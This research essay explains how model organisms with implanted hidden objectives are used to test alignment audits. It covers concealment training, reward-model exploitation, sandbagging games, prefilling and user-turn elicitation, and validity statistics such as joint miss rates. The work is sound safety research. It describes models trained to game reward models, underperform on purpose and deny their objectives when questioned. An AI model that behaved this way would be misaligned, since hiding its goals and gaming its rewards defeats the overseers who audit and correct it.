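# Testing measures of AI goals on models with a deliberately implanted objective

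## What implanted objectives are and how they are made

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then to answer as an assistant. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers, and no part of them contains a readable statement of the model's goals. Researchers who suspect that a model has a goal beyond its current task therefore have to infer that goal. A *goal measure* is any method for doing this, and existing measures use the model's behaviour, its own reports or its internals.

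A behavioural test puts the model in situations where the goal would show. For example, a tester checking for a secret loyalty can request a few dozen policy memos and see whether they favour one country. Self-report, in which the tester asks the model about its goal, takes less work but is less dependable. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange in which a user asks a model about its hidden goal. The model denies having a hidden agenda and mentions in passing that July has 31.0 days. The researchers had tried to train dozens of habits into the model, including the use of needless decimals, so its behaviour in this exchange is more informative than its denial.

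Internal measures work on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to hint at a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The researchers feed this model's activations to a second language model and ask it questions about them. Its answers reveal both the guessing game and the word.

Measures of a model's goals are hard to check. Researchers usually compare one measure with another, but agreement is weak evidence if the measures can go wrong together. Suppose a model treats every question about its goals as a cue to play a villain. It will act like a villain and describe itself as one when asked, and its activations will represent the villain too. All the measures will then agree on a goal that the model may not have in ordinary use.

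An *external criterion*, a known answer that does not come from any of the measures, would help. Researchers can get one by training a goal into a model themselves. A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property they want to study. The name comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the lab and then try to understand it. An *implanted objective* is a goal, preference or hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model and can therefore describe in advance.

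### Quirks, beliefs and objectives

That definition covers a wide range of cases. Among the simplest is the narrow quirk, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines as a trigger plus a reaction. One of the paper's models is trained to mention submarines when the context is military. The untrained model already did so in 20.7% of its replies to military prompts, and one trained version did so in 80.5%. For a preference for Italian food, the same kind of training raised the rate only from 3.0% to 11.5%. An implanted quirk is a change in how often a behavior occurs, and it need not involve pursuing a goal.

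An implanted false belief is different again, because it changes what the model takes for granted while it does whatever it was already doing. Szablewski and colleagues also train models on eight false facts about baking cakes. Testers check whether a belief has taken hold by seeing whether the model reasons from it in related questions and keeps to it when challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on documents often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

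An objective in the stricter sense guides behaviour in cases that the training did not demonstrate. For example, Anthropic researchers built a model with such an objective for an auditing game, and Sheshadri and colleagues replicated it on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Developers who train assistants on human feedback use a *reward model*, a network that scores answers in place of human raters, and these models make systematic errors. The implanted objective is to exploit those errors, so the model does things it has learned reward models overrate, whether or not they benefit the user.

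The replication makes this testable. The training documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films, give country populations in parentheses or remind people to vote. A later stage rewarded the model for acting on the biases, but the researchers held out five and removed every example in which one of the five applied. The finished model also exploited the held-out biases more often. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, so it is natural to read that version as a bundle of separate quirks. However, the documents had described the held-out biases too, so the model did not have to discover them, only to go from knowing about a bias to acting on it.

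Benchmarks tend to mix these categories. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implants 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to one described as "secretly wants user to become attached". The word "wants" describes what the researchers intended the training data to show. It doesn't establish whether the resulting model pursues attachment in unfamiliar situations or has merely picked up a warm manner.

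### The training routes

Researchers usually implant an objective by *fine-tuning* a finished model, which means training it further on new data. Methods differ in what the data contain.

*Transcript distillation* trains a model on conversations that demonstrate the target behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues began with a Claude model and gave it a system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. The prompt told Claude to act as "PRISM-4", a fictional assistant with the target behaviour, and never to admit to that behaviour. Another Claude model drafted 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones where the behaviour should not appear. It turned each scenario into a plan with an opening message, then played the user for two turns. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model they were training, Llama, would behave normally on most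 inputs. They then trained Llama on all 6,000 transcripts, adjusting its weights to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the assistant's messages more probable. The transcripts did not include the description of the behaviour that Claude had been given.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour instead of demonstrations. For each behaviour in *AuditBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. A smaller model expanded these into 40,000 documents, and Llama trained on them as if they were more pretraining text. At test time, a system prompt tells Llama that it is PRISM-4, so the behaviour comes from a false belief that the model holds about itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright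 and colleagues report preliminary evidence that descriptions alone can change behaviour. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to game its reward, without showing an instance of it, could raise or lower the rate of gaming.

*Preference optimisation* works from comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) each training example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and training minimises

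$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. To get pairs for the reward-model objective, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many of the applicable biases it applied, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead uses single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable.

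Most preference training of this sort happens after the developer has finished the model. Szablewski and colleagues also try an *integrated* version. They edit part of the preference data from the original training of OLMo, an open model, and then rerun that stage, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else the stage teaches.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own answers, without example answers to imitate. A scoring function rates each answer, and an update makes highly rated answers more probable. The model then writes new answers, so the training data change as the model does. The original auditing-game model went through reinforcement learning after a stage of imitation. The replication used DPO instead, because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure with limited open-source support.

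*Concealment training*, which the papers call adversarial training, comes last. After the earlier stages, models often admit to their implanted behaviour when asked, which makes them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its goals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model generate ways to elicit a confession, expand each into a plan and carry it out on a Claude model playing PRISM-4. A classifier scored how much each reply revealed, and another model rewrote the revealing replies to remove the admission. In one variant, Llama is trained to imitate the cleaned transcripts. In the KTO variant, it is also given the confessions as undesirable examples. Both variants include 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model keeps the behaviour while learning to deny it. Because this stage directly trains how the model reports on itself, any later denial is partly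 a product of that training.

The routes are easiest to compare on a single case. Take the reward-model objective, the supposed bias towards film recommendations, and a user who asks how photosynthesis works. Training examples would look roughly like this:

| Route | What one training example contains | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript distillation | The question and a sound explanation that ends by recommending a documentary | Makes that answer more probable |
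| Synthetic documents | A news article about a fictional Oxford study, which found that reward models overrate answers with film recommendations | Makes the text of the article more probable |
| DPO | The question with two answers, the preferred one with the documentary and the rejected one without | Widens the gap between the two |
| KTO | The question, one answer with the documentary, and the label "desirable" | Makes answers like it more probable |
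| Reinforcement learning | The question alone; the model writes the answer and a scorer counts the biases it exploits | Makes high-scoring answers more probable |
| Concealment (DPO) | A follow-up question about why the documentary was there; the preferred answer calls it a useful suggestion, the rejected one traces it to reward-model bias | Makes the innocent explanation more probable than the confession |

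Most of these projects train *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead of retraining all the weights. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 64, the value in *AuditBench*, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, and together they hold about one million. Each later stage gets its own adapter while the earlier ones stay frozen, and the researchers add them all to the original weights at the end. With two stages, this gives $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, where the first correction holds the behaviour and the second holds the concealment. The first correction remains intact in the sum, so someone who had the separate files could subtract the second and recover the model that confesses to the behaviour.

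Any of these procedures can leave an *implantation artifact*, a trace that a model would lack if it had acquired the same objective another way. Some artifacts are accidental. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some *AuditBench* models continued past the end of their replies and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a bug that put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. Of 2,240 transcripts with the symptom, 2,235 came from KTO-trained models. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran their experiments. An auditor testing the faulty versions could have noticed that something was odd without learning anything about the models' objectives.

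### Tools for finding an objective

*Black-box tools* use only a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box tools* read or change its activations. An auditor can be a person or an *investigator agent*, a language model that uses these tools to work out what researchers implanted in a target model. Some white-box methods use *model diffing*, which compares a model's internals before and after a stage of training, so they require a copy of the earlier version.

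In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the opening words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. An opening that imitates a debug log about to print the model's true directives can draw out an admission that a direct question does not.

Chat models use special markers to show who is speaking. In *user-turn sampling*, the auditor supplies the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write the user's message. Concealment training mostly shapes what the model writes as the assistant, so the model may still reveal its objective when it writes as the user. Before concealment training, the replicated reward-model organism wrote a user message that complained about unnecessary decimal places and cited studies of the habit. After the training, it wrote a generic question about its purpose.

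A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation vector $h$, a list of thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* is a white-box tool that applies a simple classifier to these vectors. Researchers collect activations for, say, true and false statements, fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ separates them, and then apply the formula to new cases. The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether an implanted belief spreads to related beliefs, for example whether a model taught that astronomers discovered a planet in 2025 also believes that new astronomy textbooks will come out in 2026.

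A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active both on the tokens where their model exploited a bias and on the documents that had described the biases. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual label could easily have overlooked it.

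The *logit lens* converts an activation from a middle layer into scores for possible next tokens, using the conversion the model normally applies only after its last layer. The top-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the model has computed by that point. A variant, the *Jacobian lens*, corrects for the way representations change between layers.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text and observes how the output changes. The vector can be the difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers or, for model diffing, the average difference in activations between the model organism and the model it was made from.

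An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, rescale the target model's activation vectors to the size of the oracle's own activations at those positions, add them in, and ask a question in plain English. On models with a secret word, their best oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles invent details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and sometimes succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. A reader of the text could have worked out everything in such an answer.

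## How a known objective yields error rates, and how an artifact distorts them

Agreement between measures of an AI's goals is weak evidence that they are accurate when they could all be wrong for the same reason. Psychologists addressed this problem in the 1950s, when they had many personality tests but no way to observe personality directly.

### What agreement between methods can show

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire score for honesty depends partly on how honest the person is and partly on habits that would affect any questionnaire, such as ticking the more flattering answer. They call the variation that comes from the procedure itself *method variance*. This variation can make two tests agree even when the trait contributes little to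 the agreement.

The effect can be very large. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, pupils rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at .74. The researchers also measured both traits with a word-association test, which correlated with the pupils' ratings at only .13 for courtesy and .12 for honesty. So the .74 probably reflects how pupils rate each other in general, rather than a link between the two traits. Laboratory animals showed a similar pattern. Hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when researchers measured both on an activity wheel, while hunger on the wheel and hunger in a different apparatus correlated at .48.

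Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. Two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than their scores for different traits. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than either method's own scores for different traits, though Campbell and Fiske found that this is rarely true of real tests. The comparison is still useful when the methods are not fully independent, because whatever they share should raise all the correlations between them, and the correlation for a real trait should still be higher than the rest.

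This applies fairly directly to language models. A model that plays the villain when questioned will seem to have whichever sinister goal the auditor asks about. If she asks only about sabotage, she will see the methods agree. If she also asks about secret loyalties and power-seeking, and the model scores high on all three, she has reason to suspect the questions.

Even a good table of correlations doesn't show how often the methods fail. Suppose auditors run three methods on 100 models of unknown history, and all three find no hidden objective in 60 of them. All 60 may be clean, or 40 may be clean and 20 may have objectives that none of the methods can detect. The auditors would see the same results in both cases. Statistical models can estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, but the simplest ones rely on the doubtful assumption that the methods err independently.

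### What a known answer adds

With model organisms, researchers know which models have the objective, so they can count a method's errors. A method's *sensitivity* is the share of models with the objective that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of models without the objective that it clears. Researchers can also measure the *joint miss rate*, the share of models with the objective that every method clears. The joint miss rate should matter most to a developer who releases any model that no method flags, because those missed models would be released.

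All three figures depend on what counts as a flag. An auditor who reports that "something is off" has found less than one who names the objective, so researchers need to decide what counts before they see the results.

A known answer doesn't necessarily settle whether a test works. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warn that a criterion may be no better than the test it is supposed to judge. They imagine researchers who check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test records how often patients count the dots in a figure. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the choice of which one to treat as the criterion is arbitrary.

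A training record has one advantage over the psychiatrist's diagnosis as a criterion. Researchers write it before anyone measures the model, so the measurements can't influence it. But it shows only which objective they tried to implant. If the training failed and the model doesn't hold that objective, a method that correctly finds no such objective is still counted as having missed it.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe something close to implantation. When researchers have no good external measure of a trait, they can try to induce a change in people and check whether the test detects it. But the intervention may change the test score by another path. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, who argued that a rise in test scores after coaching counts in the test's favour if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but otherwise shows that the test is a poor measure of intellectual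 ability. Similarly, training a model to have an objective may change the readings of a goal measure by some path other than the goal.

### Two paths from training to a score

In the case researchers hope for, training gives the model an objective and the objective produces the reading. But training may also leave an implantation artifact, and the artifact may produce the reading by itself:

$$\text{training}\to\text{objective}\to\text{reading},\qquad \text{training}\to\text{artifact}\to\text{reading}$$

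A behavioural test, an interview and a probe can each respond to the objective, the artifact or both. Let $s_1$ be a method's sensitivity on organisms that carry the artifact and $s_0$ its sensitivity on organisms that don't. Then

$$\text{sensitivity on organisms} = P(\text{artifact})\,s_1 + \bigl(1-P(\text{artifact})\bigr)\,s_0$$

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any artifact that each organism either has or lacks. But a benchmark usually reports only the left-hand side, while someone auditing a model that nobody tampered with wants to know something like $s_0$.

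Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Three methods each detect 90% of the organisms that carry an artifact and 30% of those that don't. Among organisms with the same artifact status, the methods succeed or fail independently. The artifact is present in 80% of organisms. Each method's sensitivity is then $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$, and the rate at which all three miss is

$$0.8\times0.1^3+0.2\times0.7^3\approx0.069$$

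| | With the artifact | Without it | All organisms (80% with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method detects | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| All three miss | 0.1% | 34% | 6.9% |
| All three would miss if errors were independent across the whole group | 0.1% | 34% | 1.1% |

All three methods miss the objective in about seven of every 100 organisms, and nearly all of these joint misses come from the fifth of organisms that lack the artifact. On models without the artifact, each method detects 30% of objectives and all three miss 34%. A researcher who knew only that each method detects 78% of objectives overall might multiply the three 22% miss rates and expect about one joint miss in 100.

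The artifact also produces all of the correlation between the methods' verdicts in this example, which is about .34 for any two methods across the whole group of organisms. When two methods have missed an objective, the third also misses it about 65% of the time, compared with 22% if errors were independent. This is the same problem as with the pupils' ratings, except that what the measures share comes from the way researchers made the models.

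In the example, joint misses are more frequent than independent errors would produce, but only because some organisms lack the artifact. If all of them carried it, each method would score 90%, all three would miss in one organism per thousand, and the errors would look independent. The benchmark's results would then look best when they were most misleading. Frequent joint misses are also weak evidence of an artifact, since some objectives may be harder to find than others.

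Knowing how common the artifact is doesn't help much either. A 78% score with the artifact in 80% of organisms is compatible with a method that never detects an objective when the artifact is absent ($s_0=0$, $s_1=0.975$), and also with a method that always detects one when the artifact is absent ($s_0=1$, $s_1=0.725$). In the second case the artifact makes objectives harder to find, which could happen if concealment training suppresses admissions that a model with the same objective would otherwise make. Researchers have to vary the training procedure to learn $s_0$.

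### Why an untouched model is a weak comparison

The easiest way to estimate specificity is to run the same methods on the base model, which is the model before researchers implanted an objective, and count any flag as a false alarm. But the training that implants the objective also changes the model in other ways, so a method can distinguish trained models from the base model using either the objective or those other changes.

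The faulty KTO-trained models from *AuditBench* went on to write the user's next message. A detector that flagged any model with this habit would find many of them and would presumably clear the original Llama, so it would get a respectable score without any information about objectives.

A *sham control* removes this advantage. Researchers train another copy of the base model through the same stages, with the same adapter size and amount of data, but on content that carries no objective. A sham trained on the faulty KTO data would have picked up the same habit, and the detector would have flagged the sham too.

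In the invented example, suppose also that one of the three methods flags 60% of models that have the artifact but no objective, and 5% of models that have neither. Base models have no artifact, so the method flags 5% of them and its specificity appears to be 95%. Shams carry the artifact as often as organisms do, so the method flags $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.05=49\%$ of them, for a specificity of 51%.

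The method flags 78% of organisms and 5% of base models, a gap of 73 percentage points. The gap between organisms and shams is 29 points. On models with no artifact, the method would flag 30% of those with the objective and 5% of those without, a gap of 25 points, so the sham comparison is much closer to the right answer here. It won't always be, because the effects of an objective and an artifact may not simply add. If a method already flags nearly every sham, its flag rate can barely rise when the objective is present, even if the method would do well on models without the artifact.

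### Clear cases and healthy controls in medicine

Medical researchers have long made this kind of comparison, and it has often misled them. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. One major reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

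A blood test for bowel cancer illustrates this mechanism. It measures carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. Patient.info's *Carcinoembryonic antigen* reports raised levels in 3% of patients at stage A, the earliest, and in 25%, 45% and 65% at stages B, C and D. The test's sensitivity would be 55% in a study with equal numbers of patients from stages C and D, but 14% in one with equal numbers from stages A and B. Each figure is a weighted average, as in the formula above, with the stage of disease in place of the artifact.

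Recruiting only healthy people as controls also makes a test's specificity look higher than it is. Few tests respond to a single disease, so many false alarms come from people with a similar condition, and those people are missing from the study. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. Researchers compare 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one in ten people tested has an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the hospital figures, but 50% of the time according to the population figures.

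The best-known estimate for real tests comes from *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999), which examined 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. It summarised each evaluation by its *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Studies that compared diseased patients with a separate control group reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

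Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 95%, which gives an odds ratio of about 67. Dividing that ratio by three while holding specificity fixed lowers sensitivity to about 54%. The 78% figure would then be a serious overstatement, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 78% and 30% in the invented example. Using the factor of three to correct results for language models would also be a mistake, because it is an average over many medical tests and does not measure the effects of training.

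Lijmer and colleagues also examined studies in which the person who established the true diagnosis already knew the test result. Odds ratios in these studies were 1.3 times as high, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.9, so the evidence for this effect is weaker. A similar problem can arise in auditing when a grader decides whether an auditor's guess matches the implanted objective, because a grader who knows the answer may read a vague guess generously. One safeguard would be to have the grader pick the matching objective from a list without knowing which model the guess was about.

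Obvious control groups don't always inflate accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pools studies of a genetic test, and dropping those with obvious control groups made no material difference. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In a 2026 review of image-reading software for a hip disease, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled odds ratio of 111, lower than the 423 from four studies whose controls had other diseases. With so few studies, other differences between them could easily explain this. Still, the direction of the bias has to be measured in each case, because assuming that every organism benchmark overstates its methods' accuracy is also a guess.

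A method's error rates on a benchmark don't show how likely a flagged model is to have a hidden objective. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that sampling the sick and the well separately provides no information about how likely a given person is to be sick, before or after the test. If a benchmark's designers chose equal numbers of models with and without an implanted objective, a flag from a method with 78% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right 94% of the time. If only one model in a hundred had a hidden objective, a flag from the same method would be right about 14% of the time.

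A model with a strongly trained objective is a clear case in the same way that a late-stage tumour is a clear case of a disease. Unlike the medical cases, model organisms can also contain artifacts, which are by-products of training. Clear cases and artifacts affect the error rates through the same arithmetic. Researchers can address the first by including models with weaker objectives, but that won't remove an artifact if the training procedure still produces it.

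### Separating the objective from the procedure

Campbell and Fiske's idea of crossing traits with methods suggests a design for this. Researchers implant each of several objectives by each of several training routes. With four objectives (say flattery, exploiting reward models, loyalty to one country and fostering attachment) and four routes (transcripts, synthetic documents, DPO and reinforcement learning), this takes at least 16 organisms. Each route also gets its own shams. Researchers then use every measurement method to score every model for all four objectives, including those the model doesn't have.

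The scores for objectives a model lacks are what make the design informative. Consider one method's flattery score across the whole set:

| Where the flattery score is high | What the method probably responds to |
|---|---|
| Flattery organisms from every route, and no other models | The objective |
| Every model trained on transcripts, including the shams | Something that transcript training leaves behind |
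| All organisms and all shams | Fine-tuning in general |
| All organisms and no shams | The presence of some objective, or a trace that the shams failed to reproduce |
| Flattery organisms trained on transcripts, and no other models | Unclear: a trace specific to that combination, or flattery that took hold by only one route |

The last row is hard to interpret. If flattery organisms trained on documents hardly flatter anyone, a method that finds nothing in them hasn't failed. To tell whether the method missed the behaviour or there was little to find, researchers need organisms that show the behaviour equally often whichever way they learned it.

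Each training method needs its own sham. For synthetic documents, researchers could write 40,000 articles about PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in *AuditBench*, that give it a release date and an office address but no unusual behaviour. For transcripts, they could sample conversations from a Claude model that plays PRISM-4 with no special instructions. For DPO, they could choose the preferred answer in each pair by coin toss. But random preferences, unlike real training, give the model nothing consistent to learn, so this sham may have a fainter trace than the organisms do. Training on a harmless regularity, such as a preference for British spelling, would be a closer match but would give the sham a small quirk of its own. It seems sensible to include both kinds. Researchers also need a sham for concealment, which they could make by training a model to deny a behaviour it never had.

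Finally, researchers write the interview questions, fit the probes and set the thresholds using organisms and shams from three routes, then test the methods on the fourth. Without this step, a method could do well on all four routes by learning a separate trace for each. To do well on a route left out of development, it has to rely on the objective or on a trace common to all the routes. The result could depend on which route is left out, so researchers can repeat the test with each route in turn, refitting the methods every time.

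The weak point is that all four routes in this example could easily leave the same trace, since each fine-tunes a finished model on a fairly narrow set of data. The shams would reveal that trace if it came from fine-tuning as such, but probably not if it arose only when the data taught an objective. The integrated training that Szablewski and colleagues ran on OLMo would be a more demanding choice for the held-out route, because it mixes the quirk into an original training stage and adds nothing afterwards. Even then, a good result would cover only the routes that researchers tried. Similarly, Campbell and Fiske argue that researchers can show that a test distinguishes a trait from the alternatives they measured, but can't generalise dependably beyond those.

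The design also needs more than one organism per cell. With only 16 organisms, a joint miss rate of 6.9% would produce about one joint miss, and a rate of 1.1% would most likely produce none. That difference is far too small to tell the two rates apart, and even a result of no joint misses would leave rates of up to about 17% plausible at the usual 95% level. Ten organisms per cell would produce about 11 joint misses at the higher rate and two at the lower, which is a usable difference. However, ten organisms that share an objective, a route and most of their training data are likely to fail in similar ways, so the effective sample would be smaller than 160.

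## The case for treating implanted objectives as ground truth

Researchers often build model organisms because they see no other way to grade an *alignment audit*, a systematic investigation into whether a model pursues objectives its developer did not intend. An auditor who reports that a model secretly pursues high scores may be right, or may have found a plausible but wrong explanation for a dozen odd transcripts. If nobody knows the model's objective, readers can judge the report only by how convincing it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that the company trained a model with a known objective so that there would be clear criteria for judging the auditors' answers.

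In the usual format, an *auditing game*, a red team trains a model with a defect and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to find it. These games can expose failures that would go unnoticed if methods were only checked against each other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team that fine-tuned five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. The blue team tried black-box tools, readings of the models' internals and further training, but the red team's record showed that it could not reliably identify the underperforming models. However, the post *Auditing games for sandbagging*, about the same game, notes that some of these models were probably too similar to harmless models whose full ability testers had not yet brought out.

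### Training a model to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built the reward-model organism that Sheshadri and colleagues later replicated. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and call the organism's objective *RM-sycophancy*, where RM stands for reward model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and food blogs, about the fictional Oxford study and its 52 biases. These biases include a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. The description used to generate the documents stressed that the biases do not match what users want, so a wish to please users would be a poor explanation for exploiting them. After training on the documents, the model assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct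 answers on multiple-choice questions about the study, compared with 42% for the original Haiku, but it exploited the biases hardly more often than before.

Next, the researchers taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They told the document-trained model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in a scratchpad, then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad from the transcripts. They also removed conversations in which the model's output revealed this aim or in which any of the five held-out biases could have applied. They then trained the model on the remaining 74,177 of 98,211 conversations.

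The last training stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the prompts were ordinary questions, and the rest were attempts by another Claude model to extract the objective. The scoring function added points for each of the 47 biases that an answer exploited and took off many more if the answer mentioned reward-model biases. This penalty is consistent with the fictional biases, one of which is that reward models give low scores to answers that mention them. A model trained to pursue high scores therefore has a reason to hide that it is doing so. The training reduced how often the model discussed the biases in response to extraction attempts, from 39% of answers to 3%.

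### Why the researchers call it an objective

Marks and colleagues use "objective" in the stricter sense, for behaviour that carries over to settings outside training. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, and it allows the model to have other objectives too. Their first test uses the five held-out biases. For each bias, the researchers divided the number of answers that exploited it by the number in which it could have applied:

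| Stage of training | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because some of the behaviours are common anyway. Ordinary models put chocolate in some recipes.

A model that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to pick up the other five, which include ending a poem with extra verses about the poem itself, using a colour word in Spanish, and telling people to call 911 in a discussion of law. Anthropic points out that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's belief that reward models score them all highly. That belief may well explain why training on some of them increased the others.

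To test whether training on dozens of odd behaviours just makes a model odder in general, the researchers ran the same pipeline without the documents. The resulting models showed the behaviours at substantially lower rates. The researchers also repeated the full pipeline with two other choices of held-out biases and got similar results, so the outcome doesn't depend on one particular set of five.

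A second test uses biases that appear nowhere in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked about a different article, such as one on solar panels, and checked whether the answer contained a needless code block. A suggestible model might copy any preference it had just read about, so the researchers also tried articles that attributed the preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Their score is the rate of exploitation when the article attributes the preference to reward models minus the average rate for the other groups. It was near zero for the original Haiku and the document-trained model, and rose during the later training.

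This is better evidence than the held-out biases, because the model had never read about the new biases. It also shows a practical difference between an objective and a list of habits. If someone tells a model with this objective that reward models give high scores to something new, its behaviour should change without further training.

"Objective" is still a fairly generous word for these results. The finished model exploited held-out biases in only 45% of the cases where it could have. The tests show that its beliefs about reward models influence its behaviour across many topics, so the behaviour is more than a habit, but they don't show that it pursues high scores with much persistence.

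### The blind game

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that knew nothing about its training. Three of them also got samples of the training data. In the largest sample, about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences came from the invented documents, and the rest were ordinary pretraining data. The teams had about a day to investigate freely. They would then learn of one strange behaviour, the verses about the poem, and have about two more days to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them.

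The organisers had checked that the game was winnable. When asked directly about the Oxford study, the model could describe it and list all 52 biases. The game was also hard enough to be interesting, since a researcher with access to the weights and the data spent nine hours on an early version without finding the objective.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
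|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature linked to reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as team 1 | Odd behaviours, then prefilling, then a feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 succeeded because of one researcher, who ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that were most active on the full stop. After almost 200 features, he found one that responded to text about reward-model biases and was most active on the invented documents. He would have found it much sooner if he had looked at the word "behaviors" instead.

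Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting its quirks. They found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject to recommend a film, then examined similar features. Through one of these, they found 44 training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left the scratchpad tags. The team used the tags in prefilling attacks, which revealed more quirks. They then ran the model on a list of all the quirks they had found, and the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model bias.

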